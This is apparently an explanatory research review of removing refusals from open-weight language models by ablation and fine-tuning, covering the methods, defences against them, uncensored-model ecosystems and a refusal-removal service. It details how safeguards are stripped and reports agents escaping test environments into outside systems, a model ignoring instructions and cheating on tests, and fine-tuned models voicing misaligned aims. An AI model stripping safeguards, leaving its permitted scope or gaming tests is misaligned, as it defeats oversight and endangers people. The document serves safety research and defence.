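A model can stop openly refusing and still not help. It may change the subject, answer a milder question or talk about the topic in general terms. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) calls this "deflection" and measures how often it replaced open refusal in Gemma 2 9B after parts of the refusal direction were removed.

| Requests | | Refused | Deflected | Neither |
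|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Before | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | After | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| About the model itself | Before | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| | After | 40% | 50% | 10% |

In both cases open refusals fell by 25 percentage points, and 15 of those points became deflection. The edits removed only one component of the direction at a time, so removing the whole direction might leave less deflection. The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests that few prompts were tested.

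*Centered Ablation* (2026) reports the same behaviour in the same model, Gemma 2 9B. The paper tested a formula that predicts the first token of an edited model's reply. The formula was right more than 96% of the time for seven models but only 82.1% of the time for Gemma. In Gemma, the edit removed the opening of the refusal, but the rest of the reply still deflected the request.

This is evidence that refusals are more than stock openings, because a model that had learned only the openings would help once it lost them. Gemma has apparently also learned to avoid a request without using any of the usual phrases. Developers could encourage this by training on refusals with more varied openings, and removing a single direction might then remove less of the refusal behavior.

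A model that deflects is a particular problem as an attacker because a keyword search for refusal phrases won't catch it, and it may then write empty attacks like those Llama-3.3-70B wrote for Rahman and colleagues.

### Are other trained behaviours just as easy to remove?

The fact that refusals are easy to remove shows that refusal training is shallow only if other things a model has learned are harder to remove. Anyone with the weights can change a great deal about a model, and several studies suggest that refusal is not unusually easy to remove.

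Lee and colleagues reversed training against abusive language by changing seven vectors. Young describes earlier work that steered several behaviours in Llama 2 chat models, including refusal, by adding a difference in means to the residual stream. Joad and colleagues cite related results for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Ordinary fine-tuning can also have a large effect. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to write database queries, its score rose from 14.9 to 99.1, though much of that gain probably came from learning the expected format.

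Fine-tuning Panfilov and colleagues' attacker models to stop refusing harmed the models' instruction-following more than their general knowledge. This might mean that behaviour learned late in training is easier to disturb than knowledge learned early. But the fine-tuning was meant to remove refusals, not knowledge, so it can't show how hard knowledge would be to remove on purpose.

Refusal should also be easier to remove than most behaviours, because refusals make up only a small part of the example answers used in training. Removing them means getting the model to answer a few more requests, as it already does with almost all others. Teaching it to stop answering in sentences, for example, would go against nearly everything it learned.

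These studies show that other behaviours can also be easy to edit, but not whether refusal is easier. None of them made a fair comparison, which would apply edits of the same size against refusal and another behaviour that the same model shows equally reliably, then measure how far each falls and what else changes.

### Reliability in ordinary use

How well refusals survive editing is a separate matter from how reliably a model refuses when nobody interferes with it. Qi and colleagues' results for the chat version of Llama 2 7B show how far apart the two can be:

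| Condition | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, no attack | 0% to 1.5%, depending on the setup |
| A computer-optimised string added to the prompt | 36.5% |
| Reply forced to begin with five tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% |
| Repeated sampling with varied generation settings | 54.9% |
| Six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples | 87.9% |

This model refused nearly every harmful request typed into an ordinary chat window, so calling its refusals shallow would mislead anyone who wanted to know how it behaves there. It would be equally misleading to call the model safe to release as open weights just because it refused every harmful request in a test.

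Most of these attacks don't change the weights, so refusal's dependence on the first few words of a reply also matters for models that people can use only through a provider. The provider can at least decide whether customers may write the start of a reply or change the generation settings. Anyone who downloads the weights can do both and can also fine-tune the model.

Training a model to resist one attack doesn't guarantee that it will resist another. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 to recover after a harmful opening, which cut the success rate of the five-token attack from 42.1% to 2.8%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still removed the model's refusals, though somewhat less effectively in several cases.

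## Are refusals becoming harder to remove?

Many of the experiments so far used models from 2023 to 2025, and developers have had time to respond since then. If refusals are harder to remove from newer models, testers may have to build their attackers from older, weaker ones. The developer of Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), the optimisation-based edit, believes refusals are already becoming harder to remove and calls ordinary directional ablation "woefully inadequate" on the latest models. In November 2026 Young published the first independent test of that claim.

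### Five pairs of older and newer models

Young compared five pairs of open-weight models. Each pair has an older and a newer model from the same developer, released 9 to 23 months apart. The models in four of the pairs have 22 to 32 billion parameters, and those in the fifth are much smaller.

Young used an automated tool to edit every model with ARA and with three direction-based methods: removing the difference in means, the magnitude-preserving version of the same edit, and removing several directions found with a self-organising map. The tool also edited the small pair with a fourth direction-based method. It tried 100 versions of the edit for each model and method. Young selected the version with the fewest refusals on 100 development prompts from those with a KL divergence of at most 0.1 at the first token. The selected model then responded to 972 held-out harmful requests, and WildGuard,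 a safety classifier, identified the refusals.

The table shows how many percentage points more (or less) the newer model refused than the older one. The direction-based column averages the methods.

| Pair | Before any edit | After direction-based edits | After ARA | Residual refusal after ARA, older → newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 6.1% → 40.4% |
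| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 13.3% → 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 4.9% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7% → 18.9% |

The OLMo pair fits the developer's account well. Direction-based edits worked much less well on the newer model, while ARA worked about equally well on both. The larger Qwen pair is evidence against the account, because ARA lost more of its effect on the newer model than the direction-based edits did. In each of the four main pairs, at least one method left the newer model with no more refusals than the older one.

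Some of the increases also existed before editing. The newer Qwen and Mistral models already refused more than the older ones, and subtracting that initial difference leaves almost no increase after direction-based edits in either Qwen pair and a fall of 19.2 points in Mistral. Subtraction is a crude correction, since a point means something different at 90% refusal than at 50%. Young therefore also measured the share of originally refused requests that each model still refused after editing. After direction-based edits, this share was 43.4 points higher for the newer model in the OLMo pair and 13.5 points higher in the small pair, though the second difference could be noise.

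### Luck, prompts and effort

Each search begins with random settings, so a second search can find a different edit. When Young repeated all ten searches on the small pair, residual refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14.2-point increase after ARA disappeared.

From these repeats, Young estimated that a single result has a standard deviation of 9.2 points. Comparing an older model with a newer one involves two such results, so the difference has a standard deviation of

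√(9.2² + 9.2²) ≈ 13 points

and a gap of less than about 26 points could easily be luck. Only 5 of the 16 gaps in the main pairs were larger. (Each main search ran only once, so this assumes that results vary as much in large models as in small ones.) Young also tried a second model of the noise, in which results vary most when refusal is near 50%. The average increase after direction-based edits in the OLMo pair was the only one in the table that stood out under both.

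The results also depended on the test requests. After direction-based edits, Gemma 4's refusal rate was 49.3 percentage points higher than Gemma 2's on 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled, but 6.8 points lower on the 772 requests from public test sets. One of those edits, removing the difference in means, failed to reduce Gemma 4's refusals, which went from 89.3% of requests to 90.1%. ARA cut them to 0.6%, so a test of the difference-in-means edit alone would have made Gemma 4 seem highly resistant.

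Gemma and OLMo resist removal partly because their layers rescale their outputs, which restores some of the removed direction. When Young corrected the magnitude-preserving edit for this, refusals fell by a further 19.9 points in Gemma 4 and 7.5 in Olmo 3.1, but Gemma 4 also lost 21.4 points of average ability. The gap between the two OLMo models narrowed only from 61.4 points to 57.0, so something else must account for most of it. One possible cause is that refusals open in more varied ways, but Young did not measure this.

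The strongest reason to doubt that refusals are becoming harder to remove comes from models that other people had already edited and published. Young tested eight of them, and four refused less than the best edit found by the study's search. A public version of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4% of the requests, against 14.0% for Young's best edit. A public version of Olmo 3.1, the model that had looked most resistant, refused 0.7%, against 10.8%. These versions differed more from the originals than Young's limit encouraged, but their average ability stayed within one point.

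"Harder to remove" therefore means harder within 100 tries and under a tight limit on divergence, and people who want a model that doesn't refuse can ignore both limits. Young concludes that a model's apparent resistance depends on which models are compared, how they are edited, how much effort goes into the search and how refusals are counted, so it is weak evidence about newer models in general. That seems right, and four main pairs are also too few to show that removal will stay easy.

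### What the tool counted and what the models lost

The tool searched for edits that lowered a keyword count of refusals, so Young checked that count against WildGuard's classifications. The two methods gave almost the same average refusal rate across 42 edited models when applied to the first 100 tokens of each answer, as in the tool's search. But their rates for individual models differed by an average of 7 points, in either direction. On whole answers, the keyword method gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, mostly because long, compliant answers tend to include disclaimers.

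Editing the models made the keyword count less reliable. Its agreement with WildGuard, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73 for the original models and 0.39 for the edited ones. WildGuard and a second judge model had a kappa of 0.82. Nobody labelled the answers by hand, so the two judges could have made the same mistakes. Another classifier marked only about three quarters of the non-refusals in the main pairs as harmful.

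Most edits did little damage. Averaged over five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming, scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. The limit on first-token divergence did nothing to predict which models lost ability (the rank correlation was −0.03). A measure that covers whole answers did better, with a correlation of −0.48. It takes the original model's answers to harmless prompts and averages

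log p_original(token) − log p_edited(token)

over every token in them. The first-token limit missed some large losses: OLMo 2 lost 13.2 points on a set of short programming problems after an ARA edit that had met it.

### Longer refusals

Developers can also train refusals to survive an edit. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that abliteration works because refusals are so short and alike that they leave one concentrated signal inside the model. They fine-tuned three small models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer replies that gave a neutral overview of the topic, then refused and explained why. Another 5,711 ordinary examples helped preserve the models' other skills.

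After abliteration, the protected models still refused 91% to 97% of 550 harmful questions, while the ordinary versions refused 14% to 21%. Abliteration also reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by 38% in the ordinary version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, but by only 13% in the protected one. This supports the idea that the longer refusals had spread out the refusal signal.

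The edit damaged the protected models more. About 11% of Llama 2's answers became incoherent, and its MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8. A defender would welcome this damage, but it makes the refusal figures harder to interpret. The judge only assessed whether each answer was safe, so it could have counted a garbled reply, or one that stopped after the neutral overview, as a refusal. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, also point out that the original tests used only attacks based on the difference in means. It is unknown how well longer refusals would withstand a method like ARA.

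### Practising with the refusal direction removed

Another approach is to ablate the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, called their version ReFAT. On each harmful training prompt, it replaces the component along the refusal direction with the harmless average, much like the affine edit of Marshall and colleagues. The model then has to find other signs that the request is harmful. (Early trials in which they set the component to zero noticeably degraded the models, which is more evidence that zero can be the wrong target.)

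Yu and colleagues' second reason for this design was their finding that four quite different jailbreak methods all moved harmful prompts roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they restored the component along that direction to its usual value, most of the jailbreaks stopped working. Ablating the direction during training is therefore a substitute for generating thousands of jailbreaks to train against, and it takes less compute. According to Young's summary, ReFAT cut the success rate of ablation on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%.

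DeepRefusal, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, ablates the direction at random places:

h′ = h − Q M (r·h) r

Q is 1 if the method picks that layer and 0 otherwise, and M is defined the same way for the token. The method picks each with probability p, so with p = 0.5 it ablates about a quarter of the activations in any training pass. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, so that the model practises refusing partway through. The paper reports that attack success fell by about 95% across four model families and six attacks, but it does not cover fine-tuning attacks. The method computes r only once, before training, because the direction was unstable when recomputed during training. The model might therefore learn to refuse without r but depend on another direction that an attacker could find.

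ReFAT seems to protect refusals against standard ablation but not against every method of removing them. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) retested a ReFAT version of Llama 3 8B in *Decoy Direction Optimization*. Standard ablation succeeded on only 4.4% of harmful requests, but the automated tool that Young also used succeeded on 85.3%, nearly its rate on the unprotected model.

### Decoys

Muhamed and colleagues proposed to mislead the attacker's measurement. Their method rewires a few neurons that the model hardly uses. On a harmful prompt, these neurons add a large signal perpendicular to the refusal direction. An attacker who subtracts the harmless mean from the harmful one then gets mostly the decoy. The overlap between the attacker's direction and the real one is

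overlap = (refusal part of the difference) / (length of the whole difference)

If the refusal part is 5 and the decoy adds 50 at right angles to it, the overlap between the refusal direction and the combined direction is 5/50.2, or about 0.1, which puts them 84 degrees apart. A small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusals survive. Ablation still succeeds on 72.3% of requests when the decoys point in random directions, so Muhamed and colleagues optimise the decoys against a simulated attack. One run takes about two minutes on one graphics processor and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

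They compared their method with several defences that require training, all on Llama 3 8B. Circuit Breakers diverts the internal states that lead to harmful answers, and RepBend reshapes the model's activations more broadly. The first three result columns show attack success, and the third gives the worst case against an attacker that adapted to the defence over several rounds. The final column shows how often the unattacked model answered harmless questions that sound dangerous.

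| Defence | Standard ablation | Automated tool | Adaptive attacker | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | – | 94.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |

All four defences nearly stopped the standard attack but failed on most requests against the adaptive one. (The decoy result against the adaptive attacker comes from a version with more varied decoys.) Even ReFAT's 60% makes the defence look better than it was, because the model's conversational quality had collapsed by then. Muhamed and colleagues also assumed that the attacker neither fine-tunes the model nor has a copy from before the defence. The first assumption favours the defender, because fine-tuning has become so cheap.

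### When a low score means a broken model

A model that babbles or refuses everything gives no harmful answers, so it looks well defended. Brugere and colleagues designed a score to catch this and used it to compare seven defences under five attacks on eight models:

score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × (share of MMLU score retained)

Directness is the share of replies that answer the question asked, and over-refusal is the share of harmless questions refused. LAT, a defence that trains a model to withstand disturbances to its activations, reduced harm on Llama 3.2 1B to 0.003. But the model refused 86% of harmless questions, so its score could not exceed 0.14.

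Six of the seven defences were earlier published methods, and each of them scored below the undefended model on at least one of the eight. ReFAT did so on five. Brugere and colleagues ran these methods at their published default settings. Most of the methods they retuned in a separate search over settings improved, so the comparison somewhat understates how well the earlier methods can perform.

The seventh defence, INSEP, is their own. It trains the model to make harmful and harmless prompts hard to tell apart along the refusal direction while keeping its behaviour the same. The quantity it reduces is

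separability = (difference between the means)² / (sum of the variances)

In the earlier example, the harmful and harmless means had components of 6.4 and 1.4. If each group had a variance of 1, the separability would be 5²/2 = 12.5. Raising each variance to 10 would lower the separability to 1.25. Many prompts from the two groups would then overlap, so the model would have to base its refusals on something other than this direction.

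On Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP reduced average harm from 0.80 to 0.05 under standard ablation and from 0.85 to 0.17 under the automated tool. It had the highest average score on all eight models. However, the attackers found the refusal direction using prompts that largely overlapped INSEP's training prompts. Brugere and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or an attacker that optimises a new direction against the defended model, and earlier defences also looked strong until somebody tried a different attack.

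### Answers that are deliberately wrong

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusals and tries to make the resulting model useless for hazardous requests. While abliteration is simulated during training, the model learns to answer these requests fluently but with a critical error, such as a wrong quantity or temperature. With the simulation off, it learns to refuse and to help as it did before.

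A harmless experiment on Qwen3 14B showed that a model can learn to behave differently after abliteration. Russinovich trained the model to write a marker phrase in response to certain prompts. When the training simulated abliteration, the model wrote the phrase in 0.55% of its answers before real abliteration and 99.98% after. With ordinary training, it did so in 78.31% before and 0.14% after.

The full method met its targets on seven of eight models. A judge found fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of these models' answers to chemical and biological requests after abliteration, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models after the same attack. With repeated sampling, however, an attacker could still obtain a fully usable procedure on 8.3% of the prompts for Qwen3 14B, and on considerably more for some other models. The defence also fails if the original model is public, and it doesn't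 protect against jailbreak prompts, because it doesn't change how the unedited model behaves.

This defence affects testers as well as criminals. A tester who removed the refusals to find out what information a model can give about a hazardous subject would get wrong answers, stated confidently, and might report that the model was harmless. The developer keeps the original model and can test that instead, but outside evaluators would have to ask for it.

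### Training against fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for fine-tuning attacks. In the best-known method, TAR, the developer simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, checks whether the resulting model still prefers refusals, and adjusts the starting weights so that it does:

loss = average over simulated attacks of (harmfulness of the model after the attack)

A related method, SEAM, arranges the weights so that learning from harmful examples ruins the model's general ability.

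Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that fine-tuning defences are designed for an attacker who has to teach the model something. Most models already have the harmful knowledge, so an attacker only has to get past the refusals. Abliteration does this without fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 99% of harmful requests when the model had no defence, and on 79% to 98% when it had one of several fine-tuning defences (98% with SEAM and 83% with TAR).

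In these results, a request counts as a success if any of up to 96 differently edited models complied with it. If each edit had a 3% chance of success, independently of the others, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time (1 − 0.97⁹⁶). Someone who wants one harmful answer can try many edited models, but a red-teamer needs a single model that complies throughout a long attack. In another experiment on the same model and test set, Kuo and colleagues chose one edit in advance. It succeeded on 58% of requests against SEAM, compared with 73% for the full set of edits. Against TAR, it succeeded on 6%, compared with 26% for the full set.

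TAR therefore resists the removal of refusals in some setups, although its success rate under the full attack was 26% in one experiment and 83% in the other. It also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4, so a tester who did get past the model's refusals would have a much weaker attacker.

Kuo and colleagues' own defence simulates abliteration during training, as ReFAT does. Alone, it lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning as effective as before. When it was combined with TAR, the success rates were 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning.

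Qi, Wei and colleagues had warned about this pattern in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). According to Young's summary, they found that claims of durability are easily overstated because small changes to an attack's configuration can reverse them. Many of the attacks in this section are such changes: a different tool, another way of choosing the edit, or one more round of adaptation. A developer who reports that a defence held should therefore say which attacks it faced and how hard the attacker tried. A defence that only slows removal may still be useful against people who run a public tool once and give up.

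### Leaving the knowledge out

Most of these defences leave harmful knowledge in the model and try to control its use. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection will require removing the knowledge. One way to do this is unlearning, which means training a finished model further to erase knowledge. Russinovich decided against it because earlier work had found ways to recover knowledge that unlearning was supposed to have erased.

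Developers can also avoid teaching a model dangerous material by filtering it out of the text before training begins. Removing refusals then helps an attacker much less. Suppose a model could carry out 90 of 100 harmful tasks but refuses them all. Ablation might get it to do all 90. If filtering had left it able to do only 40, ablation could get it to do at most 40.

Filtering has limits too. It can't protect a model that already exists, as Russinovich notes, and the developer has to decide what to leave out before paying for the training run. Users can also put missing facts back by fine-tuning the model on them or placing a document in the prompt. Much dangerous knowledge has ordinary uses, so a filter strict enough to work will remove some things honest users need.

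Safety pretraining, a broader approach, builds safety into the first stage of training instead of adding it at the end. There is little evidence on how well it withstands abliteration. Young cites *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), which compared versions of one 1.7-billion-parameter model and found that the version trained with the full recipe was the most robust. Larger models may behave differently.

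Filtering training data can make a model less useful to legitimate testers. If a developer removed cyberattack material, the model could still learn the ordinary programming and patient reasoning that make up a lot of hacking. But a company that tested its own network with the model would probably have a less able tool, and removing the model's refusals wouldn't restore the missing skill. The loss probably matters less to someone who wants a model to jailbreak other models, since Panfilov and colleagues found that success at this tracked scores in psychology and philosophy more closely than scores in science and engineering. Even then, the attacking model has to recognise whether its target has produced a working exploit, which it may not be able to do if it has never read about exploits.

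## What risks do the modified models carry, and what limits them?

A tester can delete a model after removing its refusals for an experiment, but many people publish theirs, and anyone can then use them for any purpose. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic study of how these published models are used, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for "uncensored" models, meaning any without working safeguards, and then looked for the services and criminals that used them.

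### Judging a model by its relatives

Hugging Face hosted more than 700,000 language models by June 2024. Installing one takes at least ten minutes, so a single machine would need about 13 years to install them all. Lin and colleagues instead inferred whether each model was uncensored from its public description, which often names the model it came from and the data it was trained on. If those are uncensored, the new model probably is too.

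They collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", along with 1,309 datasets, and linked each item to whatever it derived from. A neural network then combined information from each item's neighbours:

new hᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

Here hᵤ is a list of numbers summarising neighbour u, W is a learned matrix, and αᵥᵤ is a learned weight for how much u matters to item v. Suppose each list held one number, 1 for clearly uncensored and 0 for clearly censored, and W left it unchanged. If a model's training data scored 1 with a weight of 0.7, and its parent model scored 0 with a weight of 0.3, the model would score 0.7 and probably count as uncensored.

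The network was trained on 1,218 models of each type and correctly classified 98.85% of the examples held back from training. That test was fairly easy, because the labels came largely from developers' and directories' descriptions of the models, which were also available to the network. A better check was to send 55 harmful prompts to 84 models that the network had marked as uncensored and 22 it had marked as censored. The uncensored models replied without a refusal phrase 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the censored models. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the uncensored models' replies at 4.24 and that of the censored models' replies at 1.94.

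The network found 11,598 uncensored models, but about 75% of them were compressed copies of other models. Many never had any refusals to remove. The most popular, with nearly 20 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that Mistral released without moderation. Seven of the ten most downloaded were ordinary releases from Mistral or the research group EleutherAI. These seven had 72.6 million downloads, about 40% of the total implied by the study's average of 15,461 per model. Lin and colleagues identified only 548 models as abliterated, although compressed copies of abliterated models would add to that.

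### Who uses them

Lin and colleagues found 52 websites and 229 open-source projects that ran on uncensored models. By their own count, 43 of the websites and 14 of the projects offered malicious services, fewer than the "hundreds of malicious applications" they write of. Most of the other projects were harmless programs for running a chatbot at home. Their definition of "malicious" includes sexual role-play, which need not involve a crime. Of the websites, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

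Muah.AI, a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, ran on two of Hartford's Dolphin models under new names. Journalists reported that it hosted prompts describing child sexual abuse. The company forbids such prompts and had begun to remove them, but some users disguised theirs.

Lin and colleagues found 32 listings on three underground forums that mentioned uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, and in the others, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for paid criminal chatbots. The seller of one such chatbot, WormGPT, claimed that it ran on GPT-J, a 2021 EleutherAI model with no refusal training. Criminals therefore already had a model that would not refuse when abliteration was introduced, though it was very weak by current standards.

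Later reports mostly describe single cases. Puresource News describes a person in a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls was directed to Heretic, the automated abliteration program. These cases show that people with harmful aims know about models with refusals removed and where to find the tools, but neither shows that the model gave useful help or that a crime followed.

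### Counting the models

NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, counted more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in 2026, according to Puresource News. The three available counts look inconsistent mainly because they include different things.

| Counted by | What the count includes | Period | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Uncensored models of any origin, including compressed copies and base models | To July 2025 | 11,598 |
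| 10a Labs | Original refusal-removed models | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 |
| NCITE | Abliterated models | 2026 | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |

The tenfold growth in NCITE's count is more informative than any of the totals, if NCITE counted the same way both times. That growth also fits 10a Labs' finding that a single automated tool made over half of the new models in early 2026.

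Hugging Face can delete a model's page, but not the copies people have already downloaded, and other sites may host the same files. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they studied, or 33%, on at least one of five other platforms. Hugging Face had labelled only 16.5% of the models as not suitable for all audiences, and it relied on users to report violations. Two of the smaller platforms promised to act on the findings.

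Deleting the pages that host these models makes them harder to find, which may be enough to stop a casual user but won't stop a determined one. The original weights are usually public, and anyone can repeat the edit for a few dollars.

### Refusal removal as a service

In September 2026, the Californian start-up Abliteration.ai began selling access to a refusal-removed version of GLM-5.3, one of the most capable open-weight models. The Chinese company Z.ai had published the original weights on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that customers send requests to Abliteration.ai's servers and can't download the edited weights, but that other people had already published abliterated versions of the same model.

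Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* quotes the company's claim that its edit leaves GLM-5.3's reasoning, coding and agentic abilities "unchanged". Other researchers have measured losses after abliteration, so this would be unusual. The company's evidence comes from its own tests. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models will not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

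The company argues that defenders must be able to reproduce what attackers do. Its co-founder, Devon, told TechCrunch that modelling bad actors lets defenders "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's summary, *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Some early demand came from companies, such as banks, that wanted to know whether a jailbreak or prompt injection could push their AI agents into unauthorised actions. The need is real, since Llama-3.3-70B mostly refused to do this work for Rahman and colleagues.

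Critics reply that criminals can buy the same help. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them to cause harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that US companies were selling dangerous capabilities without regulation. Some security companies valued such models for advanced red-teaming, while others preferred to fine-tune existing models.

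A hosted model could be safer than published weights, because the host can identify its customers, keep records and cut off anyone who misuses the service. Abliteration.ai gives up much of this advantage. It does not require standard identity checks, and for ordinary access it stores operational data but not prompts or answers. Not storing them protects honest testers' secrets but leaves little evidence for anyone investigating a crime.

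The company sells an optional control layer. According to its page *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, customers can write rules that allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request, and can log the decisions. A bank could use these rules to stop an employee from misusing the model, but a malicious customer could leave the layer switched off.

### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

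A refusal-removed model might also behave badly without being asked to. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or politics. But on a selected set of open-ended questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with never for the original model. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans.

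Two of their comparisons bear on refusal removal. Training on the same flawed code did not produce broad misalignment when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The misalignment apparently came from the deception implied in the original examples, not from the insecure code itself. They also fine-tuned a version to comply with harmful requests. It accepted such requests far more often than the insecure-code model did but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open-ended questions, so willingness to comply seems to be distinct from general malice.

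Later work found the effect in more settings. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, and a rank-one LoRA update was enough to cause it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found it in models that had never had safety training, so it does not depend on undoing refusals. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it.

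Someone who removes refusals by fine-tuning should therefore look closely at the training answers. An answer that openly does what the user asked is probably less risky than one that quietly harms the user. Ablation has no training answers for the model to imitate, so there is less reason to expect this kind of misalignment after it. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of a model's answers to Betley and colleagues' questions before and after ablation, and ablation has other off-target effects, such as the optimism that Fafuła measured.

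Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, told Puresource News about abliterated models that responded cheerfully and encouragingly to a plan to build a bomb. He worries about the effect on someone with no other social contact. The tone could do harm whether or not the models are misaligned. It is not by itself evidence of misalignment, because it could be a chatbot's usual friendliness, which a refusal would normally have cut short.

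### Risks inside a test

Even a careful test can leave harmful material behind. Lin and colleagues collected the prompts and replies from their 84 uncensored models into a test set that they planned to release with the paper. At 55 prompts per model, the set contains up to 4,620 replies, most of them without a refusal. Releasing it would help other researchers check the work, but it would also make the harmful answers available to people who never ran the models. For most purposes, a team could publish the prompts and scores and keep the replies private.

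The risk is more serious when the model can act as well as write, because an agent without refusals may attack something outside the test. The clearest evidence that agents leave their permitted scope comes from models whose refusals had not been removed. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and others escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems.

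Anthropic explained four of its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and continued the task.

Irregular, an AI security company, found a related problem in the unmodified GLM-5.3, which repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the same tests. A model that breaks the rules of an exercise may also ignore a written list of systems it must not touch.

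Removing refusals takes away one of the points at which an agent might stop. None of these tests compared an agent before and after removal, so we don't know how often a refusal would have stopped it. The models in Anthropic's incidents had not refused, after all. A network that physically can't reach the outside world is a much better limit than an instruction to stay inside. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran its own tests of GLM-5.3 in isolated environments, against targets that existed only for the test. Complete logs of the agent's actions also matter, because without them a tester may not find out that the agent left its scope.

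### What removal adds for an attacker

The harm that refusal removal makes possible depends on what an attacker could do otherwise:

added success = success with the modified model − success with the best alternative

One alternative is to jailbreak the original. In Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. On those tests, removing every refusal could therefore add at most 36 percentage points of compliance, and in some cases nothing. The same techniques did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. (Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison.)

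Compliance rates on single requests understate a modified model's advantage over a jailbroken one in a long operation, because the jailbroken model can start refusing again partway through. An attacker may also value not having to learn jailbreaks. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, which is small for a criminal business but more than most casual users would pay for a single answer.

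The original model's ability probably matters more than the edit. Anthropic had GLM-5.3 try to build complete exploits for known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. According to figures that Vonk reproduces, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. In a second test, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and its predecessor, GLM-5.2, on none. If GLM-5.2 failed because it lacked the skill, removing its refusals would not have helped.

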